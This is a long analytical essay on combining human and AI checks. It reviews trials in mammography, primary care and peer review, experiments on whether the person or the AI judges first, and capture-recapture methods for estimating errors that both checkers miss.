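Across PRAIM, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%, and called back a similar share of women. But the safety net was only part of the software, which also tagged the least suspicious scans as "normal" in the worklist before anyone had read them. Radiologists chose which scans to read with the software, and some used it for the tagged scans and switched to their usual program for the rest. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but a randomised trial would have given stronger evidence.

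The 204 cancers found after alerts come to 0.8 per 1,000 women, so the safety net may account for much of the gain. But a second radiologist read every scan and could have caught some of these cancers without the AI.

In early 2025, Penda randomly assigned AI Consult to about half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, and Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the written records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Their median visit was also longer, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

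The physicians could judge only what the clinicians wrote down, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, which can make the same care look better. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients, drafted a care plan for each and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined each patient and, in most cases, compared the two plans without being told which was which.

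The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and reported in 95% of visits that the feedback helped them provide better care. The physicians, however, found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered that by only about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. Academic doctors who read only the notes for 59 selected patients found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans than in the originals. The physicians who had examined those 59 patients found no significant difference. The academic doctors had more training and may have been right about some cases, particularly patients with high blood pressure. Still, the gap between the two groups' findings is a reason for caution about any late check that researchers evaluate from documents alone.

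*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial of AI Consult. The trial randomised 103 clinicians, who saw 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and followed the patients for 14 days. Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes and treatment plans. Treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the patients whose clinicians did not have the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimated risk of failure was lower with the tool, but the result was also compatible with no effect.

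The trial could have missed a modest benefit because there were so few failures in either group. In a Michigan Public (2026) report, a clinician named Njeri says she would have sent home a child with a possible heart defect if AI Consult had not checked her work. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. Catching errors like this can matter a great deal to a few people without changing the average outcome. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

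Outside medicine, the largest experiment took place at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, in which an AI system commented on peer reviews about an hour after reviewers submitted them. The system looked for vague criticism, unprofessional remarks and questions that the submitted paper already answered. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI pointed to results for Llama 2 in the paper, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

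The researchers randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews for feedback. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Two researchers who compared old and new versions preferred the revision in 89 of 100 cases, but that sample included only reviews where the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the comments. The feedback did not significantly affect which papers the conference accepted.

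This experiment shows more about clarity than accuracy. The system rarely flagged factual misunderstandings, because its designers required it to support each flag with a direct quotation from the paper. None of these field studies tested the same tool with the order reversed, so they cannot show how much of any benefit came from having the person judge first.

### Ignored alerts and relaxed first judgements

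When an alert comes after people think they have finished their work, many decline to reopen it. ICLR reviewers adopted 17.7% of the AI's comments, though some of the comments may not have been worth adopting. Reviewers who submitted close to the deadline were less likely to revise.

The problem was more serious at Penda. The clinics ran AI Consult silently for clinicians without access, to see what it would have flagged. When the rollout began, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so showing clinicians the alerts had made almost no difference. This was partly because the system had slowed down and alerts arrived late. During this period, an infant with low oxygen levels died after the AI had produced several red alerts. The alerts were not reliably visible at the time, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

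Penda sped up the system, appointed respected colleagues to coach others, and sent clinicians their rate of unresolved alerts and their ranking among peers. The rate of unresolved alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, possibly due to chance, and 13% in the following period.

The later trial added no incentives. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from it and judged 92% of the advice to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% of the advice in full, 57% in part and 23% not at all. The experts judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians ignored the advice completely in only 232 cases, so they followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the unjustified ones. A log that records only whether someone responded to an alert would miss most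 of these cases.

Pressure to accept more alerts helps only if most alerts are right. In the Nigerian study, Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 compare each AI recommendation with the plan of the physician who examined the patient. About 53% of the recommendations would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. The health workers followed 37% of the first group and 34% of the second, so their judgement filtered out very little bad advice. In the benefits office, where 7% of alerts are right, ranking caseworkers by how many they accepted would do harm.

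People may also take less care with the first judgement because they expect a second check. Suppose the caseworker fixes 140 errors instead of 160. The AI flags 54 of the 60 that remain, the caseworker confirms 49, and 11 errors are left instead of 8. The second check still catches most of the extra errors, provided the AI's misses are still independent. But the share of alerts that are right rises from 7% to 10%, so an office that judged the tool by this share would conclude that the tool had improved, when in fact the caseworker had become less careful.

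Evidence from Penda suggests the opposite. The share of visits in which the AI rated at least one part of the record red on its first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those without it. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. They may also have learned to write notes that satisfied the AI. Penda was coaching them and tracking their scores at the time, and the study lasted only 11 weeks, so clinicians might still relax over a longer period or with less coaching and monitoring.

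Relaxing there would be risky, because a green tick is weak evidence that the work is correct. In 34% of visits where AI Consult's last check of the treatment was green, the physicians still found treatment errors.

### Biases of the AI checker

The arithmetic above treats the AI's errors as random, but an AI can also favour certain kinds of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work.

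Choosing between two finished pieces is a different task from looking for errors in one, so a model's preference for work like its own may not carry over. If it does, an AI checker would flag correct work because it would have done the work differently, and would miss mistakes that resemble its own. Such misses would become more common as people used AI for the first pass. A caseworker who drafts an assessment with the same model that later checks it gets a much weaker check than a second reader would provide.

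An AI checker can also defer to assurances in the material it reads. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models 916 pairs of functions, each pairing a function that had a security flaw with its repaired version. The models also received notes from a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it. Some notes were true, while others falsely claimed that a missing safety check was present or that a check added in the repair was missing.

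False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. A model that read a false alarm tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it, whereas an assurance gave it no reason to look.

People often include similar assurances in their work. A caseworker's note that the wages match the pay stub might lead an AI to skip that comparison, the one the office most needs it to make. The experiment used only notes from a tool and only C and C++ functions, so the size of this effect elsewhere is unknown.

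Checking each note against the code in a separate step, then showing the model which notes had failed, worked better than telling the models to treat assurances with suspicion, which did not reliably help. When the assurances were false, the separate check raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points on 300 new pairs. A second model's gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance. The benefits office could try something similar by having the AI compare the pay stub with the entered wages before it sees the caseworker's notes. The AI and the caseworker would then each record a first answer without knowing the other's.

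## Experiments that compare the two orders

Researchers isolate the effect of order by giving similar people the same items and the same AI, and varying only when the AI's answer appears. They usually hypothesize that people who have already recorded a judgement will resist anchoring and so catch more of the AI's errors. The evidence is mixed. An influential experiment from 2021 supported the hypothesis for items the AI got wrong, but in each of two trials published in 2026, the AI-first group did better on at least one measure.

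### Cognitive forcing and its early support

Asking for a first judgement is one form of cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the technique to medicine and aviation, where people use checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and rules such as naming an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first. These interrupt quick, habitual reasoning so that people have to analyse the problem.

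In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether forcing also works against bad AI advice. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, and with what. In 75% of cases, a simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove. Some workers saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others got one of three forcing designs, in which they either chose first and could then update their answer, had to click a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often workers picked the right ingredient to remove.

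| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's suggestion wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. But it made almost no difference to overall accuracy, so it must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The averages imply that when the suggestion was correct, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if it appeared immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest, and these effects nearly cancel out.

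The same sum applies to any comparison of the two orders. Let *a* be the share of the AI's answers that are right, *G* the accuracy that the AI-first workflow gains on those answers, and *L* the accuracy it loses on the wrong ones. The AI-first workflow is more accurate overall when

*a* × *G* > (1 − *a*) × *L*

which means when *a* is above *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*). With the figures from the meal experiment, that is 19 ÷ 24, or about 79%. The simulated AI was just below this level. The exact figure is rough and would differ in other work, but it shows why an experiment with many wrong suggestions can favour forcing when ordinary work would not.

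Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing designs, so the experiment does not show that committing to an answer works better than a short wait. Forcing mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which could make forcing hard to introduce. Later results vary. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric assessments of violence risk.

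### Radiologists who kept their first answers

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested professionals on work close to their own. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, checked 40 X-rays of dogs, each for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers alongside the image. The other eight recorded provisional answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's.

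Radiologists who saw the AI's answers first followed them more often. When the AI reported a finding, they reported it too in 71% of cases, compared with 65% in the human-first group. Most of the gap came from less serious findings. For findings that needed urgent care, the figures were 67% and 65%, perhaps because radiologists looked more carefully for these regardless of what the AI reported.

Accuracy was similar in the two groups, at 91% for the AI-first group and 90% for the human-first group. The AI alone scored 94%. High accuracy was easy to achieve, because only about 7% of the possible findings were present and a person who reported nothing would have scored 93%. The share of real findings missed is more informative, and it was also similar, at 16% and 17% respectively.

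Fogliato and colleagues separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones on findings where radiologists usually agree. The AI-first group was more accurate than the human-first group when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). By the calculation above, the AI-first workflow would be better if the AI were right more than two thirds of the time. But the study had so few radiologists that these gaps could easily be due to chance.

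The human-first group revised only 70 of its 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those where it disagreed with the AI. When people revise so few answers, the AI has little effect on the results, whether it is right or wrong. Radiologists in this group found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group.

Judging first did not take noticeably longer. Both groups averaged just over three minutes per image, partly because the human-first radiologists often spent little time on the AI's answers. Individual speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a real difference.

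### When the AI's answer follows the clinician's

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders using a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with custom instructions. Seventy US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Other physicians graded the answers without knowing how each participant had worked.

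The AI-first group had a mean score of 85% and the human-first group 82%. Before seeing the AI's analysis, the human-first clinicians had scored 75% using conventional resources such as search engines and medical reference sites. The AI alone had a mean score of 87%. The paper's abstract gives 90%, which appears to be the median.

The difference of 3 points between the two orders could be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, and the results are compatible with a range from a human-first advantage of about 2 points to an AI-first advantage of about 8. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which are the parts a clinician would act on. This difference was statistically significant, but it was one of several secondary measures. The analysis also treated the cases as independent even though each clinician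 completed about four, and doing so tends to make a difference look more certain than it is.

The two groups also received different advice. Human-first clinicians pasted both the case and their own answers into the system. The model was instructed to analyse the case before considering the clinician's answers, but it did not reliably do so. Everett and colleagues sampled 29 cases from each group and compared the AI's lists with the diagnoses human-first clinicians gave for the same cases. All three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of human-first cases and 3% of AI-first cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

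Anchoring can therefore affect the AI as well as the clinician. A clinician who sees their three diagnoses repeated may take this as confirmation when the AI has copied them. The AI is also less likely to suggest a diagnosis the clinician missed, which is the main reason to consult it. A designer can prevent this by having the AI analyse the case without seeing the clinician's diagnoses, storing the result and showing it only after the clinician has answered.

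Even the compromised second opinion helped more often than it hurt. After the clinician saw the AI's analysis, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of human-first cases and fell in 8%. The trial did not test how well clinicians gather the relevant facts, because the written case summaries already contained them.

### When the AI is wrong

In Everett's trial the AI was better than the unaided clinicians, so moving towards its answers usually helped. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when an AI fails. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60%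 of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before hearing the recording. The other half classified the recording both before and after seeing the recommendation. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the AI-first group scored 65% and the human-first group 52%, although the researchers had expected the human-first group to stay more accurate.

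The human-first group's initial answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI deteriorated. The group's final answers got worse because people abandoned correct classifications after seeing the AI's wrong recommendations. Only 12.5% of participants mentioned the AI's decline without prompting, and 37.5% reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

This is good evidence that judging first did not protect these participants, but weaker evidence that it harmed them. The statistical test showed that the two groups changed differently across the four blocks, but the difference between them in the last block alone is not significant at the usual threshold in a simple comparison based on the published averages and spreads (*t* is about 1.75).

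The experiment also presented the blocks in the same order every time, so fatigue or practice may have affected the results. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording as an extra sign that something was wrong, so they cannot fully separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the wrong recommendations. But the human-first group's initial answers stayed about as accurate as before despite the same mismatched displays, so the recommendations probably caused most of the drop in accuracy. A real system would also rarely go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 items, and a slower decline might be even harder to notice.

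Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, found a similar drop in accuracy among members of the public. In their first experiment, 150 people read witness statements about three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI gave the right rating for two cases and the opposite of the right one for the third. In the human-first group, 66% of people rated the third case correctly on their own, but only 43% did so after seeing the AI's rating. In the AI-first group, who saw the AI's rating before giving their own, 34% were correct. The gap between 43% and 34% could be due to chance.

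Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the AI's wrong rating outright, but another 67 settled on "medium", which was also wrong. A measure of automation bias that counted only agreement with the AI would therefore have missed most of the harm.

The second experiment had 260 participants and used nine cases with clearer evidence, three of which the AI got wrong. When they could see the AI's ratings, 31.3% of the human-first group and 29.5% of the AI-first group got all three right. Before seeing the ratings, the human-first group had again made better judgements.

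### Why the results conflict

| Experiment | AI's accuracy | Measure | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | 94% | Findings judged correctly | 91% | 90% |
| Everett and colleagues | 87% (mean score) | Mean score | 85% | 82% |
| Schlicker and colleagues, last block | 0% | Sounds classified correctly | 65% | 52% |
| Agudo and colleagues, first experiment | Wrong on this case | People who rated the case correctly | 34% | 43% |
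| Agudo and colleagues, second experiment | Wrong on these three cases | People who rated all three correctly | 29.5% | 31.3% |

The results may conflict partly because of differences in how accurate the AI is compared with the person. People who see the AI's answer first tend to follow it more, which helps if the AI is more accurate than they are and hurts if it is less accurate. The small AI-first advantages in the first two rows fit this account. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice* also fits it, reporting two laboratory experiments in which teams made predictions. Teams adopted early advice more readily and made better decisions with it, but performed worse with it when the algorithm was poor.

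In Schlicker's last block, the AI was wrong every time, so the human-first group should have had its largest advantage, but it did not. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves. Participants' confidence in their own initial answers declined sooner than their trust in the AI, even though those answers were as accurate as before. People who repeatedly see a supposedly 96% accurate system contradict the answers they have recorded may conclude that they are the ones making mistakes.

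Other experts react in the opposite way. *The Devil's Advocate* describes an experiment in which 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians diagnosed swallowing disorders from video, using both orders. Judging before seeing the AI's answer helped with cases of medium difficulty. In difficult cases it could lower accuracy, because the physicians resisted a late contradiction that challenged their sense of themselves as experts. Seeing the AI's answer alongside the video reduced this resistance but risked automation bias in simpler cases. Mars's radiologists, who had a median of nine years' experience, also kept nearly all their first answers. By contrast, almost half of Schlicker's participants had no professional experience.

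How each experiment collected the final answer may matter as much as experience. At Mars, a radiologist's provisional answers stood unless the radiologist changed them, and hardly anyone did. Schlicker's participants had to classify every sound a second time. Agudo's human-first group had to confirm or modify the AI's rating rather than their own, so the AI's answer became the default even though the person had judged first. People changed their minds far more in Schlicker's and Agudo's experiments than at Mars. None of the researchers varied this detail on its own, so the explanation is untested. Still, a designer who chooses a human-first workflow has to decide whose answer takes effect if the person does nothing.

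*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts who had recorded an initial assessment then shifted about halfway to the AI's assessment on average, and further under time pressure. Shifting halfway is reasonable if the expert and the AI are about equally accurate, but harmful if the AI has stopped working.

The best evidence for judging first comes from *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, by Yin, Ngiam and colleagues. Physicians who received AI advice after making their own diagnosis were more accurate than those who received it with the clinical information, and both groups did better than physicians without AI. The human-first physicians also processed the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling right advice from wrong. However, the experiment required physicians to think aloud, which may have made them examine the AI's reasoning more closely than a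 busy clinician would. This could have helped the human-first group in particular, since they had their own reasoning to compare with the AI's.

Small samples also make the results harder to interpret. With 19 radiologists, or 24 participants per group, chance can create or hide a difference of a few points, and researchers who examine several measures are likely to find an advantage on at least one. Each difference in the table, taken alone, is compatible with order having no effect, although Schlicker's two groups did change differently across the four blocks.

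The copying that Everett and colleagues found can explain only their own result. The other AIs in the table had no access to the person's answer, because the researchers had fixed the AI's output in advance or the AI worked from the image alone. Copying is a greater risk in workflows built on chatbots, since people often type their own view into the same conversation.

### When to choose each order

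An AI-first workflow makes sense when the AI is more accurate than the reviewers on the items they see, and someone regularly tests whether this is still true. The AI's overall accuracy can differ greatly from its accuracy on those items. In the benefits office, the AI is right on 94.9% of all records but on only 27% of the flagged ones that the reviewer opens. It could therefore help to have the reviewer form a view of these records before seeing which entry the AI disputes. Doing the same for the cleared records would prevent very few errors, because the AI is right on 99.8% of them.

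The value of judging first also depends on how the reviewer can settle the question. These experiments asked people to interpret images, sounds, symptoms or testimony, where an early suggestion can change what a person notices. The order should matter less when the AI flags wages that do not match a pay stub, because the reviewer can compare the two figures. Showing the discrepancy immediately then saves the reviewer from reading the whole record. The order would matter more for a judgement such as whether two adults count as one household. No experiment described here tested either kind of document check.

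A human-first workflow is the better choice when the AI's accuracy is unknown or likely to change, and the reviewers know the work well enough to give a useful first answer. Its main advantage may be the record it leaves, because that record can reveal a failing AI even if the reviewers don't notice. Suppose people's first answers to a yes-or-no question are right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent of the AI's. If the AI is 90% accurate, the two will agree on 70% of items:

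(0.90 × 0.75) + (0.10 × 0.25) = 0.70

If the AI's accuracy falls to 50%, agreement falls to 50%, and if the AI is always wrong, agreement falls to 25%. A manager could see this drop without knowing the right answer to any item. It would give the manager a reason to investigate, though it would not show whether the people or the AI had got worse. The warning is much weaker in an AI-first workflow, because the reviewers' answers shift toward the AI's.

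Judging first may also preserve skills that people need when the AI fails. The teams in *Timing of Algorithmic Advice* put less effort into making sense of a problem together when advice came early. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026), a mathematical model rather than an experiment, compares what people can contribute after 30 cases of AI-led or independent work. In 23 of the 135 settings it examines, the better workflow for the next case depended on which one people had used before. If an organisation starts with the AI going first, its staff could eventually have little to add by judging first.

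A workflow could also use both orders. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, which would limit the extra effort and annoyance. This requires predicting which cases those are, and an AI's own confidence is a poor guide if its calibration has failed along with its accuracy.

The person who makes the first judgement may not be the right one to settle a disagreement with the AI. Agudo's participants often gave up correct answers, while the radiologists at Mars almost never changed their answers, although the AI was more accurate than they were. Agudo and colleagues recommend that a person judge first, the AI give a second opinion, and another person or a committee decide when the two disagree.

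## Two independent checks with a referee

Agudo and colleagues recommend an arrangement close to parallel checking. Breast screening programmes in several countries already have two radiologists read each scan separately, a practice called double reading. Much of the evidence on replacing one of the two checkers with an AI therefore comes from mammograms.

### Three ways to combine two answers

Once both checkers have answered, an organisation can act if either one objects, act only if both do, or send disagreements to arbitration. In the benefits office, the caseworker from the earlier example finds 160 of the 200 errors and raises no false alarms. The AI finds 180 and raises 490 false alarms. If their misses are independent, both find 144 of the errors, the caseworker alone finds 16, the AI alone finds 36, and both miss 4. The arbiter is a second caseworker who confirms 90% of the real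 errors and accepts 10% of the false alarms.

| Rule | Errors missed | Correct records spoiled | Records the arbiter reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act if either objects | 4 | 490 | 0 |
| Act only if both object | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Send disagreements to arbitration | 9 | 49 | 542 |

Acting whenever either checker objects misses the fewest errors but lets every false alarm through. This rule works best when an objection leads only to a closer look. In the study design of *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram separately, and suspicion from any of them sends the scan to a meeting of radiologists, so no woman has further tests merely because one reader objected.

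Requiring both checkers to object removes the false alarms, but it misses more errors than either would alone. It also gives the AI a veto over the caseworker, since the 16 errors that only the caseworker found stay in the records.

Arbitration falls between the two on both kinds of error and requires 542 more readings, of which about one in ten concerns a real error. It leaves slightly more faulty records than requiring both to object (58 against 56), so the choice depends on how much worse a missed error is than a spoiled record. The human-first workflow, where the caseworker answered the AI's alerts, also leaves 58, but only if a caseworker reconsiders their own decision as well as a fresh colleague would. The radiologists at Mars kept nearly all their first answers, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

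The labour saving comes from replacing one of two caseworkers with an AI. Two caseworkers reading everything would make 20,000 first readings, while one caseworker paired with an AI makes 10,000, and the arbiter adds 542 readings.

Arbitration takes different forms. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* describes 46 English screening centres, of which 13 used a third reader to settle disagreements and 33 used a group. Some centres also arbitrated when both readers wanted to recall the woman, to reduce the number of recalls.

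### When both checkers miss the same errors

The figure of 4 shared misses assumes that the two checkers miss errors independently. If their sensitivities are *a* and *b*, they miss an error with probabilities 1 − *a* and 1 − *b*. When the misses are independent, the chance that both miss it is (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which here is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%.

To allow for correlation, score each checker 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The two scores multiplied together equal 1 only when both miss, so the average of that product is the chance of a shared miss. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is the correlation *r* times the two standard deviations. For a score of this kind the standard deviation is √(*a*(1 − *a*)), which gives

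P(both miss) = (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

With sensitivities of 80% and 90%, the square root is 0.12. A correlation of 0.4 adds 4.8 percentage points to the 2% expected under independence, so both checkers miss 6.8% of the errors, or about 14 of the 200. The AI misses 20 errors in total, and the caseworker finds about 6 of them, compared with the 16 an independent caseworker would find.

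The correlation cannot exceed two thirds in this example, because at that point the caseworker misses everything the AI misses. All 20 errors remain, and the office would miss no more errors without the caseworker.

Two checkers' misses can be correlated even if the checkers never communicate, because some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose both catch all of 100 easy errors, but of 100 hard ones the caseworker catches 60 and the AI catches 80. Their overall sensitivities are still 80% and 90%, and their misses on the hard errors are independent. Yet they both miss 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 = 8 errors, twice the 4 expected from multiplying their overall miss rates.

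Shared evidence also causes both checkers to miss the same errors. A caseworker and an AI that work from the same file will both miss wages from a job that the applicant never disclosed. Giving them different evidence, such as an interview for one and payroll data for the other, would probably reduce these shared misses more than having them review the same file separately.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

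Two independent checks also allow an office to estimate how many errors remain. Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, considered two proofreaders who find *A* and *B* misprints, with *C* in common. If the text contains *M* misprints and the readers notice each one with probabilities *p* and *q*, then *A* is roughly *Mp*, *B* is roughly *Mq* and *C* is roughly *Mpq*. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves

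*M* ≈ *AB* ÷ *C*

Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* gives the number of errors both checkers missed as (*A* − *C*)(*B* − *C*) ÷ *C*, where *A* and *B* are the numbers each checker found and *C* is the number both found. The formula uses one checker's finds to test the other. The caseworker found 144 of the 180 errors the AI found, or 80%, so the caseworker's 160 finds are probably about 80% of the total. That makes the total 160 × 180 ÷ 144 = 200. Together the two found 196, which leaves 4 that both missed.

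Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the ones they catch, release them and see how many turn up in a second catch. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* reports that readers of Polya's note traced the formula to a 1949 paper in which demographers estimated vital events such as births and deaths. One reader pointed out that the formula fails when the two lists share no items, because it then divides by zero. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) gives a rigorous justification of the approximation for independent proofreaders.

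Polya called independence "an essential assumption". As the correlation between the two checks rises, the second check adds less, yet the formula estimates that fewer errors remain. At a correlation of 0.4, the caseworker and the AI find about 154 errors in common, instead of the 144 expected if they were independent. The estimated total falls to 160 × 180 ÷ 154, or about 187. Together they have found 186, so the formula estimates that about 1 error remains, when 14 do. At the highest possible correlation, it estimates that none remain, when 20 do.

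Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, similarly warned that the conclusions of a model that gave every misprint the same chance of detection could be extremely misleading if some misprints are harder to notice. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, later tested capture-recapture on inspections of requirements documents with known defects. They found that the estimates tended to be too low and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors, and they recommended a version that allows for differences in how hard defects are to find.

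The results from two checkers are not enough to estimate the correlation between them, because they provide three counts (errors found by both, by the first only and by the second only) and there are four unknowns: the total number of errors, the two sensitivities and the correlation. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that count cases of disease in this way, strongly recommends at least three sources for this reason. Chun (2006), in *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model*, proposes a method that uses the correlations among several inspectors. The benefits office could have a second caseworker independently read a sample of the records.

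El Emam and Laitenberger are more optimistic about two inspectors. In their simulations, using the estimate to decide whether to inspect a document again led to better decisions than never reinspecting. The estimate worked well when its assumptions held, but a person and an AI reading the same file probably break them. The office could still treat the figure as a rough minimum and look again if it were high, such as 30 remaining errors, without taking an estimate of 1 as a good reason to stop.

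False alarms push the estimate the other way. In *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) studied the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude released in November 2026. They estimated how often parts of the proof use one another by comparing a simple text search with a complete index. Of the search's matches, 81.8% were genuine, and the estimate was 1.22 times the true value. These figures are reciprocals (1 ÷ 0.818 = 1.22), and they show algebraically that this holds whenever one of the two lists is complete and correct.

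False flags would distort the office's estimate far more. If the office counted all 670 of the AI's flags as errors, it would estimate 670 × 160 ÷ 144, or about 744 errors, in records that contain 200. The arbiter has to decide which flags are real before the office calculates the estimate, and any real error the arbiter wrongly dismisses is left out of the calculation.

The estimate also fails if one checker sees the other's answer. Suppose the caseworker sees the AI's flags first, confirms all 180 real errors and finds nothing else. Both lists then contain the same 180 errors, and the formula gives a total of 180 with none remaining. The caseworker no longer finds the 16 errors that the AI missed, and the office can't tell from the estimate that any were missed. The same happens if the AI reads the caseworker's conclusions, as it did with the clinicians' diagnoses in Everett's trial. In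 the research on data extraction that Gartlehner cited, two people working independently also made somewhat fewer errors than a pair in which the second person checked the first person's work.

### AI as one of two readers in breast screening

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a trial of parallel checking in routine screening at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's results. If any of the three found a scan abnormal, two radiologists discussed it with access to all the results and decided whether to recall the woman. Because all three readers assessed the same women, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

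| First readers | Scans flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with the AI raised the number of flagged scans by 21%, but recalls fell by 4% and the readers found 11 more cancers. The discussion removed the extra false alarms. Karolinska Institutet (2023) reports that the hospital adopted the combination of one radiologist and AI in June 2023, and lists the software's developer, Lunit, among the trial's funders.

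Dembrower and colleagues could not count the cancers that all three readers missed, because women with normal results had no biopsy. Polya's formula probably underestimates the number, because it ignores that a cancer faint to a radiologist is often faint to the AI too. The two radiologists found 250 cancers and the AI 246, with 227 in common, which gives an estimated total of about 271 and implies that all three readers missed only 2. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* reports that interval cancers, meaning those found between screenings after a normal result, followed 0.17% of examinations in Norway's screening programme. The same rate in Stockholm would produce about 94. Many of these would have been invisible or absent at screening, but probably far from all.

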